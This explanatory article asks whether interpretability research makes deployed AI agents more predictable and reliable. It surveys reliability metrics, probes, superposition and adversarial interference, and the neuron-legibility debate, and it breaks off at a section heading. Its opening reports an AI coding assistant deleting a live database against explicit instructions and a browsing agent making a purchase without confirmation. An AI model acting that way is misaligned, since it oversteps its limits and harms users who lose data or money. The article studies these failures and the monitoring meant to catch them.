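# Does progress in interpretability make deployed AI systems more predictable and reliable?

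## What interpretability, predictability and reliability mean and how they are measured

Interpretability is the study of how an AI model's internal workings produce its behaviour. Reliability, an older idea from engineering, is how dependably a system does its task across repeated runs and changing conditions, and how well people can foresee and survive its failures. Many researchers expect progress on interpretability to improve reliability, since people can usually predict how a machine will behave and repair it better once they understand it. Testing this causal claim requires clear definitions of both terms and a way to quantify reliability.

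The question has become practical because companies deploy models that nobody can fully explain. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers design only the process by which a neural network learns, and in almost all cases do not understand the mechanisms it produces. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes several failures of deployed systems. A Replit coding assistant deleted a live database against explicit instructions. OpenAI's Operator, which uses a web browser on a person's behalf, made a purchase without the user's confirmation. Air Canada's chatbot told a bereaved customer that he could claim a discount after his trip, but the airline refused the claim, and a tribunal ordered it to pay damages.

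### Looking inside a neural network

In *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, Rudner and Toner (2021) think "black box" is not quite the right name for the problem of understanding neural networks, because developers can see everything inside one. A simple model that predicts salary from age and years of schooling has two main parameters, one that multiplies age and one that multiplies schooling, and anybody can compare them to see which counts for more. A deep neural network has millions or billions of parameters, which interact with the inputs and with each other in complicated ways. Researchers can look at every parameter and still not know why the network mistook a cat for a dog.

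*The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) similarly argues that neural networks are software, specified entirely in mathematics and code, so the limits on predicting them come mostly from how hard they are to understand. It also describes a large exception, scaling laws, which are formulas that forecast a network's error at the end of training from its size, its data and the computing power used to train it. These formulas work without any knowledge of what happens inside the network, so at least one useful kind of prediction does not require interpretability.

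Interpretability researchers study activations, the long lists of numbers that a language model computes between its input and output. A feature is a pattern in the activations that represents something recognisable. One pattern might grow stronger when the text is about cooking, and another when the writer sounds angry. Features rarely correspond to single neurons. Sharkey and colleagues recount that researchers who examined neurons one at a time kept finding some that respond to several unrelated things. This fits the hypothesis of superposition, that a network stores more features than it has neurons.

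A sparse autoencoder is a separate network used to undo that mixture. It re-expresses the activations as a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. The activations for a complaint about an overcooked dinner might be re-expressed as "cooking" and "annoyance" instead of thousands of unlabelled numbers. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) teaches the method for this purpose and treats individual neurons as poor units of interpretation.

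A probe is a simpler tool, a small classifier that predicts one property from the activations. Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026), in *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, built one to predict whether a coding agent (a language model that works in a loop with tools) would complete its task. They took the activations at each point where the agent settled on a command, averaged them over the whole attempt, compressed the average to 64 numbers and fitted a logistic regression, which turns those numbers into a probability of success. On Linux command-line tasks, with a 14-billion-parameter model from the Qwen family, the probe ranked a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure 81% of the time (an AUROC of 0.81, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect).

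The probe is a white-box method, because it reads the model's internals. A black-box method uses only inputs and outputs. In the same experiment, a black-box method that used the probabilities the model assigned to its output words scored 0.63. A better one, which tracked how those probabilities changed over the course of the attempt, scored 0.74. The probe's advantage was therefore large over the first method and modest over the second. Much of what follows depends on comparisons of this kind, because there is little reason to examine a model's internals if a black-box method works just as well.

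### What reliability means

Engineers classically define reliability as the probability that a system performs its intended function without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) argue in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* that a reliability claim needs a definition of failure, a description of the operating conditions, and documented evidence, which may stop being valid as soon as the model, the prompt or a tool changes. Average accuracy on a benchmark, a fixed set of test tasks, measures capability and omits most of what a reliability claim needs.

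Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University accept the classical definition but argue that nobody can yet apply it to AI agents. An agent may reach a correct result through a forbidden step, so it is unclear what counts as a failure. It may encounter any web page or instruction, so there is no fixed mix of demands over which to calculate a failure rate. The software and users around it also keep changing. They therefore propose twelve working measurements, grouped under consistency, robustness, predictability and safety, four headings they found recurring in the safety standards of aviation, nuclear power and other industries.

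Consistency means giving the same result when somebody runs the same task again. Run an agent several times on each of $T$ tasks, and let $\hat p_t$ be the share of runs in which it solves task $t$. Outcome consistency is then

$$C_{\text{out}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(2\hat p_t - 1\right)^2$$

Each task's score is one minus the ratio of the variance across runs to the largest variance a pass-or-fail outcome can have. A task that the agent always solves or always fails scores 1, and a task that it solves half the time scores 0. With five runs per task, four successes score 0.36 and three score 0.04.

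According to Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, an earlier version of the formula wrongly gave zero to every task whose runs didn't all have the same result. The range of 30% to 75% that Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan's *New Paper* reported for the preprint is therefore out of date. Other consistency measures compare which actions an agent takes from run to run, the order in which it takes them, and how much time and money it uses.

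Robustness means maintaining performance when wording, tools or surroundings change. It is measured as accuracy under the disturbance divided by ordinary accuracy, capped at 1. The Princeton group used three disturbances: failures injected into the agent's tools, format changes such as reordered data fields, and paraphrased instructions.

For predictability, each attempt $i$ needs a confidence $c_i$ between 0 and 1 and an outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure. Calibration is the agreement between stated confidence and the actual rate of success. To measure the calibration error, one sorts the attempts into bins by confidence, ten bins of equal width according to Princeton's *Methodology*, and compares mean confidence $\bar c_b$ with mean success $\bar y_b$ in each:

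$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b}\frac{n_b}{N}\left|\bar y_b - \bar c_b\right|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of attempts in bin $b$, and $N$ the total. The calibration score is one minus this error. AUROC checks something separate, namely whether successes get higher confidence than failures. The Brier score responds to both:

$$P_{\text{Brier}} = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(c_i - y_i\right)^2$$

(Most authors leave out the "one minus", so that lower is better.)

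Confidence estimates can be well calibrated and still be nearly useless. In the experiments of Mammen and colleagues, a DeepSeek model solved 22.5% of its command-line tasks. The method based on output probabilities had a calibration error of only 0.006 on these tasks, which is close to perfect, but its AUROC was 0.48, so it was no better than chance at telling successes from failures. Its Brier error was 0.175. Predicting a 22.5% chance of success for every task would have scored slightly better, at 0.174.

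This scheme defines safety narrowly, as one minus the product of the probability that the agent breaks a rule and the average severity when it does, with weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 1 for low, medium and high severity. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall score because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does something catastrophic the other 1% could still have a good average. The scheme also leaves out alignment, which is whether a system pursues what its developers and users intend, so an agent could score well on every measure here while pursuing the wrong goal.

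### Two agents with the same accuracy

Suppose two agents each attempt ten tasks, five times per task. The steady agent solves eight of the tasks every time and never solves the other two. The erratic agent solves each task in four of its five attempts. Both succeed in 40 of their 50 attempts, so both would score 80% on a benchmark.

The steady agent has an outcome consistency of 1, and the erratic agent has $(2 \times 0.8 - 1)^2 = 0.36$. If runs are independent, the erratic agent's chance of doing the same job correctly five times in a row is $0.8^5$, or about 33%. The steady agent's chance is 100% on eight of the jobs and zero on the other two, and an engineer who finds those two can hand them to a person. The erratic agent can be more useful when answers are easy to check, because the user can try again. Three tries will produce at least one success 99% of the time, while retrying doesn't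 help with the two jobs the steady agent always fails.

The steady agent's results could also be forecast more accurately than the erratic agent's. The steady agent could in principle state 100% on eight tasks and 0% on two, for a perfect Brier score of 1. For an erratic agent, the best forecast based only on the task is 80% every time. That forecast is perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC is 0.5 and its Brier score is 0.84. A better forecast would have to use information about the particular run, such as an error message or a sign in the activations.

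The consistency formula does not correct for chance, which matters when an agent runs each task only five times. An agent with a 50% chance of success on every run would average 0.2 over many tasks, although its true score is 0. Published scores are therefore slightly too high.

### Confidence and foresight

The Princeton measure of predictability assesses whether a system's own confidence indicates when it is likely to fail. In everyday use, a system is predictable if an outsider can say in advance what it will do. A thermostat is predictable in this everyday sense, even though it produces no confidence estimates. A model might estimate its confidence in its answers very accurately and still do something nobody expected in a new setting.

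Models are not very good at estimating in advance how likely they are to succeed at a task. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025), models estimated their chance of success on 1,140 programming tasks before trying them. All were overconfident, although most could tell the tasks they would solve from the others better than chance.

*Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) compared ways of predicting a model's behaviour, using either the model itself or outside sources. It measured how often models did certain things under varying conditions, such as how often a model abandoned a correct answer in each subject when a user pushed back. A model's description of itself had a correlation of only 0.04 with its behaviour. When the model was given its own record under other conditions, the correlation rose to 0.19. A separate model given the same record reached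 0.28. The average behaviour of the other models, which used no information from the model in question, was the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.53.

That average works where models behave alike. On one of the agentic evaluations it dropped to −0.09, and there an outsider needs to know something about the particular model. A record of its past behaviour may not be enough. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) shows formally that an AI's behaviour in one domain need not determine its behaviour in another, because several different internal models of the world can fit the same record. It defines weak predictability as being able to rule out at least one decision in the new setting, and strong predictability as being able to rule out all but one. Even weak predictability is useful if it rules out the dangerous decision.

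### What the Princeton study found

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing, file handling and several steps of reasoning. τ-bench simulates customer service for an airline; they used 26 of its 50 tasks because an earlier audit found errors in the other 24. Each agent ran each task five times. They set the temperature to zero where a model allowed it; temperature controls how random the choice of words is. The remaining variation came from sources such as rounding in the arithmetic and the load on the provider's servers. After each task, the agent rated its own confidence from 0 to 100.

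Accuracy rose steadily over the 24 months spanned by the models. Overall reliability, the average of consistency, robustness and predictability, rose only a little, with a moderate gain on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. Calibration improved clearly. AUROC improved on τ-bench but stalled on GAIA, and it got worse for some recent models. Most agents handled broken tools well, but several lost accuracy when the instructions were reworded. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action from run to run but take them in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, and the group suggests that larger models vary more because they have more ways to approach a task.

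Three model profiles on the tracker, Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku*, Princeton's *GPT-5.2* and Princeton's *GPT-5.5*, give these figures for τ-bench:

| Model | Accuracy | Outcome consistency | Calibration | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 20.5% | 0.761 | 0.329 | 0.411 | 0.380 |
| GPT-5.2 | 60.3% | 0.795 | 0.728 | 0.567 | 0.695 |
| GPT-5.5 | 79.5% | 0.829 | 0.890 | 0.720 | 0.844 |

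The consistency of Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from 2024, can be compared fairly with that of GPT-5.5 because their accuracies are equally far from 50%, so the formula allows both the same amount of variation. GPT-5.5 was nearly four times as accurate, and its consistency was 0.83, compared with 0.76 for Claude 3 Haiku. Its gain in the Brier score was much larger, but most of that gain reflects confidence that matches its average accuracy. A forecaster who answered "79.5%" for every GPT-5.5 task would have scored about 0.837, compared with the model's 0.844.

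The claim that consistency is low everywhere needs some qualification. Outcome consistency counts failing every time as consistent, so in the tracker's combined table for both benchmarks, the least accurate agent (16.7%) scores 0.80, close to the most reliable agent's 0.83. The four most accurate agents all score between 0.81 and 0.87, and the lowest scores belong to agents of middling accuracy, where the formula leaves the most room for low scores. Even so, a score of 0.83 over five runs means that the outcome varied between runs on between 18% and 27% of tasks, which is a lot for a system that issues refunds.

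The group acknowledges several limits to the study. Its two benchmarks cover only a narrow range of real work. Each benchmark used a single scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and runs it in a loop, and another scaffold might have produced a quite different profile. A language model judged the safety violations. Running agents at zero temperature may make them look steadier than they are in use, and the choice of metrics is partly subjective. Writing for a general audience, Rabanser and colleagues add that accuracy might rise so high that the other measures stop mattering. For unsupervised high-stakes work, they put that level at 99.9% to 99.999%, and they doubt that current agents are on track to reach it.

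The newest models in the study are GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and stronger ones have come out since. Some later results suggest that more capable models do give more consistent answers. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026) compared a weaker model, Luna, with a stronger one, Sol, at diagnosing software faults, with three passes per case. The share of cases solved at least once was only 2 to 7 percentage points higher for Sol, but the share solved in some passes and missed in others was 7–8%, compared with 32–36% for Luna. In *Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (2026), agents judged whether simulated financial returns were predictable. Three runs on identical data agreed in 70–85% of cases for the three leading models, and in 15–45% for the smaller Qwen3-32B.

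Results on hard tasks still vary widely between runs. *ChiProgramBench* (2026) had agents work out a circuit by experimenting on its pins, and two runs of GPT-6 Astra on the same task differed by 15 percentage points on average. Much of this variation doesn't show up in average scores. *HEPToolBench 1.2* (2026) repeated a suite of particle-physics tasks five times on ten models and found that their overall scores hardly changed, although 49 of the 280 combinations of model and task switched between pass and fail at least once. The Princeton result is best read as a sound warning against measuring accuracy alone, and is weaker evidence that consistency has stopped improving.

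### Where interpretability could make a difference

Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour or achieve some other practical goal. The goals they list include monitoring models, modifying them and predicting what they will do in new situations. The relevance of these goals to the four dimensions varies widely.

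Interpretability could help most directly by providing better estimates of a system's confidence. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) reports that probes on a forecasting model's activations recovered a well-calibrated confidence that the model's stated probability distorted. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) reports that probes can estimate a model's chance of success before it writes anything, and that what is hard for a model differs systematically from what people find hard. A deployer could use such estimates to send doubtful tasks to a person or a better model. The agent would fail as often as before, but fewer of its failures would reach a customer. However, only developers and people who run open models themselves can use these probes, because commercial interfaces to models like GPT-4 and Claude do not expose internal representations. Rabanser and colleagues relied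 on the agents' own ratings partly for this reason.

People need more than a probe to predict what a model will do. If several internal representations are consistent with the same observed behaviour, understanding the mechanism could in principle show which one the model has, and therefore how it will behave in new situations.

Interpretability could improve safety through audits that find dangerous tendencies before release and monitors that read a model's activations and halt an action before it does harm. It could also improve robustness. If researchers could find the internal pattern through which a harmless paraphrase disrupts an agent's performance, they could retrain the model or steer it, which means adding something to its activations or removing something from them as it runs.

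Consistency is the hardest part of reliability for interpretability to improve. *Same Feedback, Different Answer* (2026) cites several studies in which identical requests produced different outputs even when the model always took its most likely next word. When rounding and server load cause this variation, explaining the model's features won't remove it. At most, interpretability might identify which decisions are close enough for a rounding error to change.

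## Whether what makes a model hard to interpret also makes it unpredictable

People who expect interpretability to make AI systems reliable often assume that the same tangled structure makes neural networks both hard to understand and erratic. Research that untangled it would then help with both problems. But if the problems have separate causes, a company could come to understand its model much better and still see it fail as often and as unexpectedly.

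### Four combinations

A model can be hard to interpret or unpredictable without being both. Doctors use a scoring rule called CURB-65 to judge how dangerous a case of pneumonia is. It gives one point each for confusion, high urea in the blood, fast breathing, low blood pressure and an age of 65 or over. Anyone can read the rule and work out a patient's score in their head, so the rule is easy to interpret and its output is easy to predict, though what happens to the patient may not be.

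Rule 110 is a cellular automaton, a row of cells that each hold 0 or 1 and all update together. A cell becomes 1 if it or its right-hand neighbour is 1, except when the cell and both its neighbours are 1. That is the whole program, and it is easy to read, yet Matthew Cook proved that it can carry out any computation a computer can. So no general method can determine in advance whether a given pattern will ever appear, and in practice people find out by running it. The same starting row always gives the same result, so this difficulty doesn't come from randomness.

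Some opaque systems are quite predictable, at least in aggregate. If an image classifier is well calibrated, about 900 of every 1,000 images it labels with 90% confidence will have the right label. A hospital can plan its checking around that number without knowing how the network works internally, but it can't tell which 100 or so labels are wrong. Scaling laws make even coarser predictions. The training loss of a model with $N$ parameters is roughly proportional to $N^{-\alpha}$, so with $\alpha = 0.1$ a model ten times larger should have a loss about 21% lower, but the law doesn't predict how it will answer any particular question.

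An AI agent working on an open-ended task is usually hard to interpret and hard to predict. For example, GPT-6 Astra got uneven results across its attempts to work out the same circuit.

So being hard to interpret and being unpredictable don't have to occur together. In neural networks, they still might because they share a cause. The most likely shared causes are superposition and size.

### Superposition and interference

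Suppose a network has two neurons but needs to record three features, say "cat", "car" and "boat". It can give each feature its own direction in the plane of the two activations, with 120 degrees between them:

$$f_1 = (1,\,0), \qquad f_2 = \left(-\tfrac12,\ \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right), \qquad f_3 = \left(-\tfrac12,\ -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right)$$

A later part of the network measures how strongly a feature is present by taking the dot product of the activations with that feature's direction. If only "cat" is present, at strength 1, the activations are (1, 0) and the three readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. The network sets negative readings to zero, which leaves the correct values of 1, 0 and 0. If "cat" and "car" are both present, each gets a reading of only 0.5. If all three features are present, they cancel and every reading is 0. The scheme therefore works well as long as the features are sparse,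 meaning that most of them are absent most of the time.

In this example, "cat" raises the first neuron's activation and the other two features lower it. A researcher who studied that neuron alone would call it polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several unrelated things. In 2022, researchers trained small networks on artificial data and found that the networks store extra features in this way when the features are sparse.

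The unwanted contributions to a reading are called interference. For feature $j$, the total is

$$\sum_{i \neq j} a_i \langle f_i, f_j \rangle$$

where $a_i$ is the strength of feature $i$ and the angle brackets stand for the dot product. As *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) explains, a network can learn thresholds that suppress small false readings, but this works only while the total stays small. The mathematics behind superposition promises accurate recovery, with high probability, when the active features are random. It promises nothing when somebody has chosen them.

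As a rough calculation, suppose 100 features each overlap with a target feature by 0.1, some positively and some negatively, and an input changes each of them by 0.05. If the changes have random signs, they mostly cancel and the target's reading moves by about 0.05. If an attacker chooses the signs so that every change pushes the same way, it moves by 0.5. A threshold of 0.2 would block the first change but not the second, even though each feature changes by the same amount in both cases. Altering an input slightly to produce a wrong output is called an adversarial attack. The 2022 work had already demonstrated such attacks in toy models, and the vulnerability compounds from layer to layer.

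*Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) extended the idea with experiments on toy models and on vision transformers, a common kind of image model. How sparse the features were in the data and which ones tended to occur together determined how the networks arranged them. That arrangement could be used to predict which image classes would be easiest to attack and whether an attack on one network would transfer to another. This is the best evidence for a common cause, because the packing that makes neurons hard to read also creates a specific weakness.

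This evidence is limited, however. The experiments show that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable, but not that it is necessary. It can't be necessary for adversarial weakness in general, because an ordinary linear classifier with thousands of inputs has the same weakness and no hidden features to untangle. Tiny input changes that all follow the signs of its weights add up to a large change in its output. Adversarial inputs are also a special case. A customer who rewords a request isn't choosing the signs of 100 changes, so interference in ordinary use should be closer to the random case, which the network's thresholds can handle. The experiments therefore don't show that interference is why agents lose accuracy when someone paraphrases their instructions.

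Neurons can also be hard to interpret when features don't interfere with each other. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* describes three ways this can happen. In the simplest, a network stores two features in two neurons along rotated directions, such as (1, 1) and (1, −1). Each neuron responds to both features and so looks polysemantic, but the features don't interfere because their directions are at right angles. Such a network would be hard to understand by examining single neurons, but the rotation would not make it easier to attack.

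### Size, long tasks and random errors

A larger network has more parts to examine, and the Princeton group suggested that it also has more ways to approach a task. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested whether models' errors become more random as the models grow. They divided the error on each question into two parts:

$$\text{Error} = \text{Bias}^2 + \text{Variance}$$

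Bias measures how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance how widely its answers scatter around that average. "Error-incoherence" is variance as a share of total error, added up over all the questions. It is 0 if the model makes the same mistakes every time and 1 if its mistakes are entirely inconsistent.

The steady and erratic agents of the previous section show the difference. Both succeed 80% of the time, so both have an error of 0.2 if a success scores 1, a failure scores 0, and error is the mean squared distance from 1, as it was for coding in the study. The steady agent has no variance, so its incoherence is 0. The erratic agent has a squared bias of $(1-0.8)^2 = 0.04$ and a variance of $0.8 \times 0.2 = 0.16$, so its incoherence is $0.16/0.2 = 0.8$.

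Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on software repairs and on questions about science, general knowledge and AI safety, usually with at least 30 attempts at each. Errors were more random on questions where the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Long reasoning is partly a sign of a hard question, so the researchers also split the attempts at each question into shorter and longer halves. Errors were considerably more random in the longer half, even though accuracy was about the same in both.

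Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors at every difficulty level. As size increased, their remaining errors became more systematic on easy questions, but on the hardest ones they became more random or stayed about the same, a trend the group calls noisy. In a separate experiment, the group trained small transformers to imitate an optimiser, a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. Bias fell much faster than variance as these models grew, which suggests that they learned the right target sooner than they learned to move towards it consistently.

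Total error fell as models grew, although the random share of it sometimes rose, so these results do not show that large models are more erratic. The models date from 2025 and the size comparison stops at 32 billion parameters; in some of the later results in the previous section, stronger models gave more consistent answers. The study also did not investigate the mechanism. One explanation it offers is that small deviations accumulate over a long sequence unless something corrects them. If so, the problem comes from the length of the task and would also affect a small, well-understood system. Errors were less consistent with longer reasoning, even though longer reasoning gives a developer more plain text to read.

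In the study, averaging $E$ answers from o4-mini divided the variance by $E$ and left the bias unchanged, without requiring any understanding of the model. Averaging is harder for an agent, which can't average over 32 attempts at deleting a file. Interpretability is probably best suited to explaining the bias that remains after averaging. A systematic error recurs, so an investigator can reproduce it and look for the mechanism, whereas a random error may have no explanation beyond two options having been nearly tied.

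### Unpredictability that has nothing to do with opacity

A language model computes a probability for every possible next word, and separate software then picks one at random, according to those probabilities. If the model gives "yes" 60% and "no" 40%, someone who understood every neuron in it still couldn't predict which word the user would see.

Even at temperature zero, where the software always picks the most likely word, outputs vary because computers round numbers. On a calculator that keeps three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 gives 1,000, and adding another 4 changes nothing. Adding the two 4s first gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. The order of addition therefore affects the result. Providers process users' requests in batches, and the size of a batch can change the order in which the chip adds numbers. The differences are tiny, but when two words are almost equally likely, they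 can change which one the software picks, and all the text after that point may be different.

Researchers at Thinking Machines Lab traced the problem to this cause in 2025. They sent one prompt about the physicist Richard Feynman to a large Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses began with the same 102 tokens (words or pieces of words), after which 992 said that Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and eight said "New York City". When the researchers rewrote the arithmetic routines so that the order of addition no longer depended on the batch, all 1,000 responses were identical, though the model ran more slowly. This completely removed one kind of inconsistency, and the researchers found the fix without examining any of the model's features.

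Performing the same arithmetic every time doesn't make a model's behavior predictable when its surroundings change. The actions of an agent that books flights depend on prices, the layout of the airline's website and what the customer types next. Someone with a full account of the model might be able to predict how it would react to each possible page, but couldn't use that account to predict which page the agent will find.

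### The argument that neurons are legible after all

So far the discussion has taken for granted that neurons are hard to read. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay that Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire published in October 2026, disputes this. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron poles have one main job and about 7% have two related jobs, while 2–4% are not yet understood. (A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, since a neuron can do one thing when positive and another when negative.)

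Cammarata helped establish the view that neural networks mix unrelated things, which he now rejects. Researchers saw proof of it in a famous neuron in InceptionV1, an early image model, that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*, he now thinks both share a pointed V shape, because the neuron also responds to fox faces and V-shaped flames, while rounded shapes reduce its activation. His general explanation is that neurons grow offshoots during training. One language neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy" and so looks arbitrary to anyone who hasn't seen the earlier stages.

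In his experiments with InceptionV1, the last layer of the original network had almost no neurons he could interpret. He then applied architectural changes that other researchers had developed to help deep layers learn, and kept the size and the training data the same. In the new version, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. The same fault therefore seems to have made this network learn poorly and made its neurons hard to interpret. Fixing it improved both, although better learning isn't the same as more predictable behaviour.

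Cammarata offers the 90% figure as a rough indication and says that it depends on how one counts weak activations and what one is willing to call "one thing". Comparing it with the 1.7% of neurons that his 2023 project at OpenAI could interpret is also misleading, because the models, tools and criteria all differ. A fairer comparison comes from Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, which reports that he went back to GPT-2 XL, the model behind the 1.7%, and found one main meaning for about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons. That is still a very large increase, though some of it must come from a looser definition of a single meaning.

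Other work supports a more modest version of the claim. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to the essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write a short description of what each neuron does. Using only the description, a second model could distinguish text that makes the neuron fire from random text with 95% accuracy. They also switched neurons off, then replaced the missing activity with values simulated from the descriptions. This repaired 73% of the repairable damage where the neurons fire strongly. They accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined what neurons contribute to a model's output instead of what makes them fire. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled.

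Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called the essay interesting but said it did not significantly change the big picture. According to IBTimes UK, he thinks it defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely and that several of its examples still look polysemantic. The V-shape neuron shows why this is hard to judge, since a sufficiently abstract description can unite almost any list of things. A description therefore has to be tested by whether it predicts what the neuron does on new inputs. The companion paper's 95% result is a start, but telling a neuron's preferred text from random text is a fairly easy test.

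Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, agrees with Cammarata about neurons but expects superposition in the residual stream, the running list of numbers that each layer reads and adds to, where the need for compression is much greater. She doubts that a network could tolerate superposition everywhere, because the interference would create too much noise. If she is right, the neurons could be fully interpretable while features still interfered with one another in the residual stream, and the adversarial weakness described above would remain.

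### From legible parts to a predictable whole

If Cammarata is right about the neurons, an engineer would have an accurate label for nearly every part of the model, much as anyone can have the complete rule for a cellular automaton. To predict what the model will do, the engineer would also need to know how the parts act together, which the labels would not show. Nanda raises this objection in the Hindustan Times article, giving the example of a neuron that recognises pointed objects but could be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires in combination with one that represents socks.

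A model uses many neurons to process each token, and the number seems to grow with the model's size. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need per token if their loss may rise by no more than 2.9%, the increase that Tigges and colleagues had accepted. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the number needed rose from about 14,000 in the smallest model to about 286,000 in the largest, although the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. Even if 99% of those 286,000 neurons were labelled correctly, nearly 3,000 per token would be labelled wrongly. The 286,000 neurons also form about 41 billion pairs. Most pairs surely don't matter, but an engineer can't tell from the labels alone which ones do.

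In a passage quoted in the newsletter thezvi, Cammarata responds to worries about scale by comparing interpretability to a jigsaw puzzle or a crossword, in which each piece placed limits what the others can be. Larger models also have narrower neurons that are easier to recognise, so understanding a whole network may be easier than understanding only the parts people care about. AI agents can now do much of the labelling, which makes the attempt practical. Cammarata calls it highly speculative that this might be most of what the field needs.

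In an early attempt to use legible neurons, Shone and Dunlap (*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, 2026) picked out neurons by their descriptions and used them to detect harmful text. The neurons did better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did. Because they need no training data, an engineer could use them for a problem that nobody has collected examples of yet.

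None of these results is a forecast of what a model will do. Tigges and colleagues tested their descriptions on individual neurons, for example by checking whether a reader could predict when a neuron fires, simulate its activity or write text that activates it strongly. A stricter test would be to give someone the descriptions and a new prompt, ask them to predict the model's answer, and compare their prediction with one from a person who has seen only the model's past answers.

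## Predicting behaviour on new inputs from internal mechanisms

Several research groups have studied a model's internals on familiar inputs, used what they learned to predict its behaviour on unfamiliar ones, and checked the predictions. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) described the hope behind such work, that interpretability might become a "test set for safety" which would show whether a model that seems safe in training will also be safe in use. For that paper, a group at Anthropic trained sparse autoencoders with up to 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet.

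They pointed out that this hope depends on their analysis holding for inputs unlike those they had studied. They were encouraged that features learned only from text also responded to images, and that a feature for security flaws responded both to discussions of such flaws and to code containing them. They called this evidence very preliminary and thought they had probably found only a small fraction of the model's features.

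An explanation can fit all the familiar data and still be wrong about new inputs. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, illustrate this with a neuron that makes a translation model choose masculine words. Suppose that in the data every doctor is male and every man is a doctor. The neuron might represent "doctor" or "male", and the data can't show which. A sentence about a female doctor would, because the two explanations predict different translations. They therefore want interpretability researchers to make falsifiable predictions. They also cite a real failure in which a feature found in chat data and linked to refusing requests did not carry over to ordinary web text.

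### Checking whether a model still uses the same mechanism

In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) used a three-step method to try to predict when a language model would answer wrongly after its inputs changed. They assumed that a model which answers a type of question reliably does so by some systematic procedure. If it still follows that procedure on a new input, its answer is probably right.

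The first step is to propose a high-level causal model, which is a short description of a procedure the language model might follow. In one task, the language model reads a sentence such as "Anna and Ben were working at the library. Ben decided to give a book to" and must supply the name that appears only once. A simple procedure would be to work out whether that name came first or second, then output the name in that position. The description therefore has one intermediate variable, the position, which is "first" in this example.

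The second step is to locate that variable in the activations. The researchers run the model on two inputs, called the base and the source, and copy part of the source's activations into the base run:

$$r_{\text{new}} = (I - Q^\top Q)\,r_{\text{base}} + Q^\top Q\,r_{\text{source}}$$

Here $r$ is the list of activations at one point in the network, and $Q$ specifies which directions to copy. If $Q$ picked out only the first of three numbers, a base of (2, 5, 1) and a source of (7, 3, 4) would give (7, 5, 1). A variable is usually spread over many numbers, so an optimiser has to learn $Q$ by searching for directions whose replacement changes the answer as the high-level model predicts. If the base is the sentence about Anna and Ben, and the source is a sentence whose answer is the second name, the network should answer "Ben" instead of "Anna".

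The third step, counterfactual simulation, makes the prediction. The researchers take the variable's value from a new input, copy it into $k$ familiar examples that the model answers correctly, and count how often the answers change as expected. Let $V$ be the variable, $B$ everything else in the activations, and $Y$ the answer:

$$P(Y \mid V) = \mathbb{E}_B\big[P(Y \mid V, B)\big] \approx \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\mathbf{1}\left[\hat y_i = y_i^{*}\right]$$

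Here, $\hat y_i$ is the model's answer to familiar example $i$ after the swap, $y_i^{*}$ is the answer the high-level model predicts, and the bracket equals 1 when they match. The new input's score is the share of familiar examples in which the copied value produces the expected answer. A low score means the model probably did not compute the variable properly, so its answer to the new input is suspect.

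### Results on five tasks

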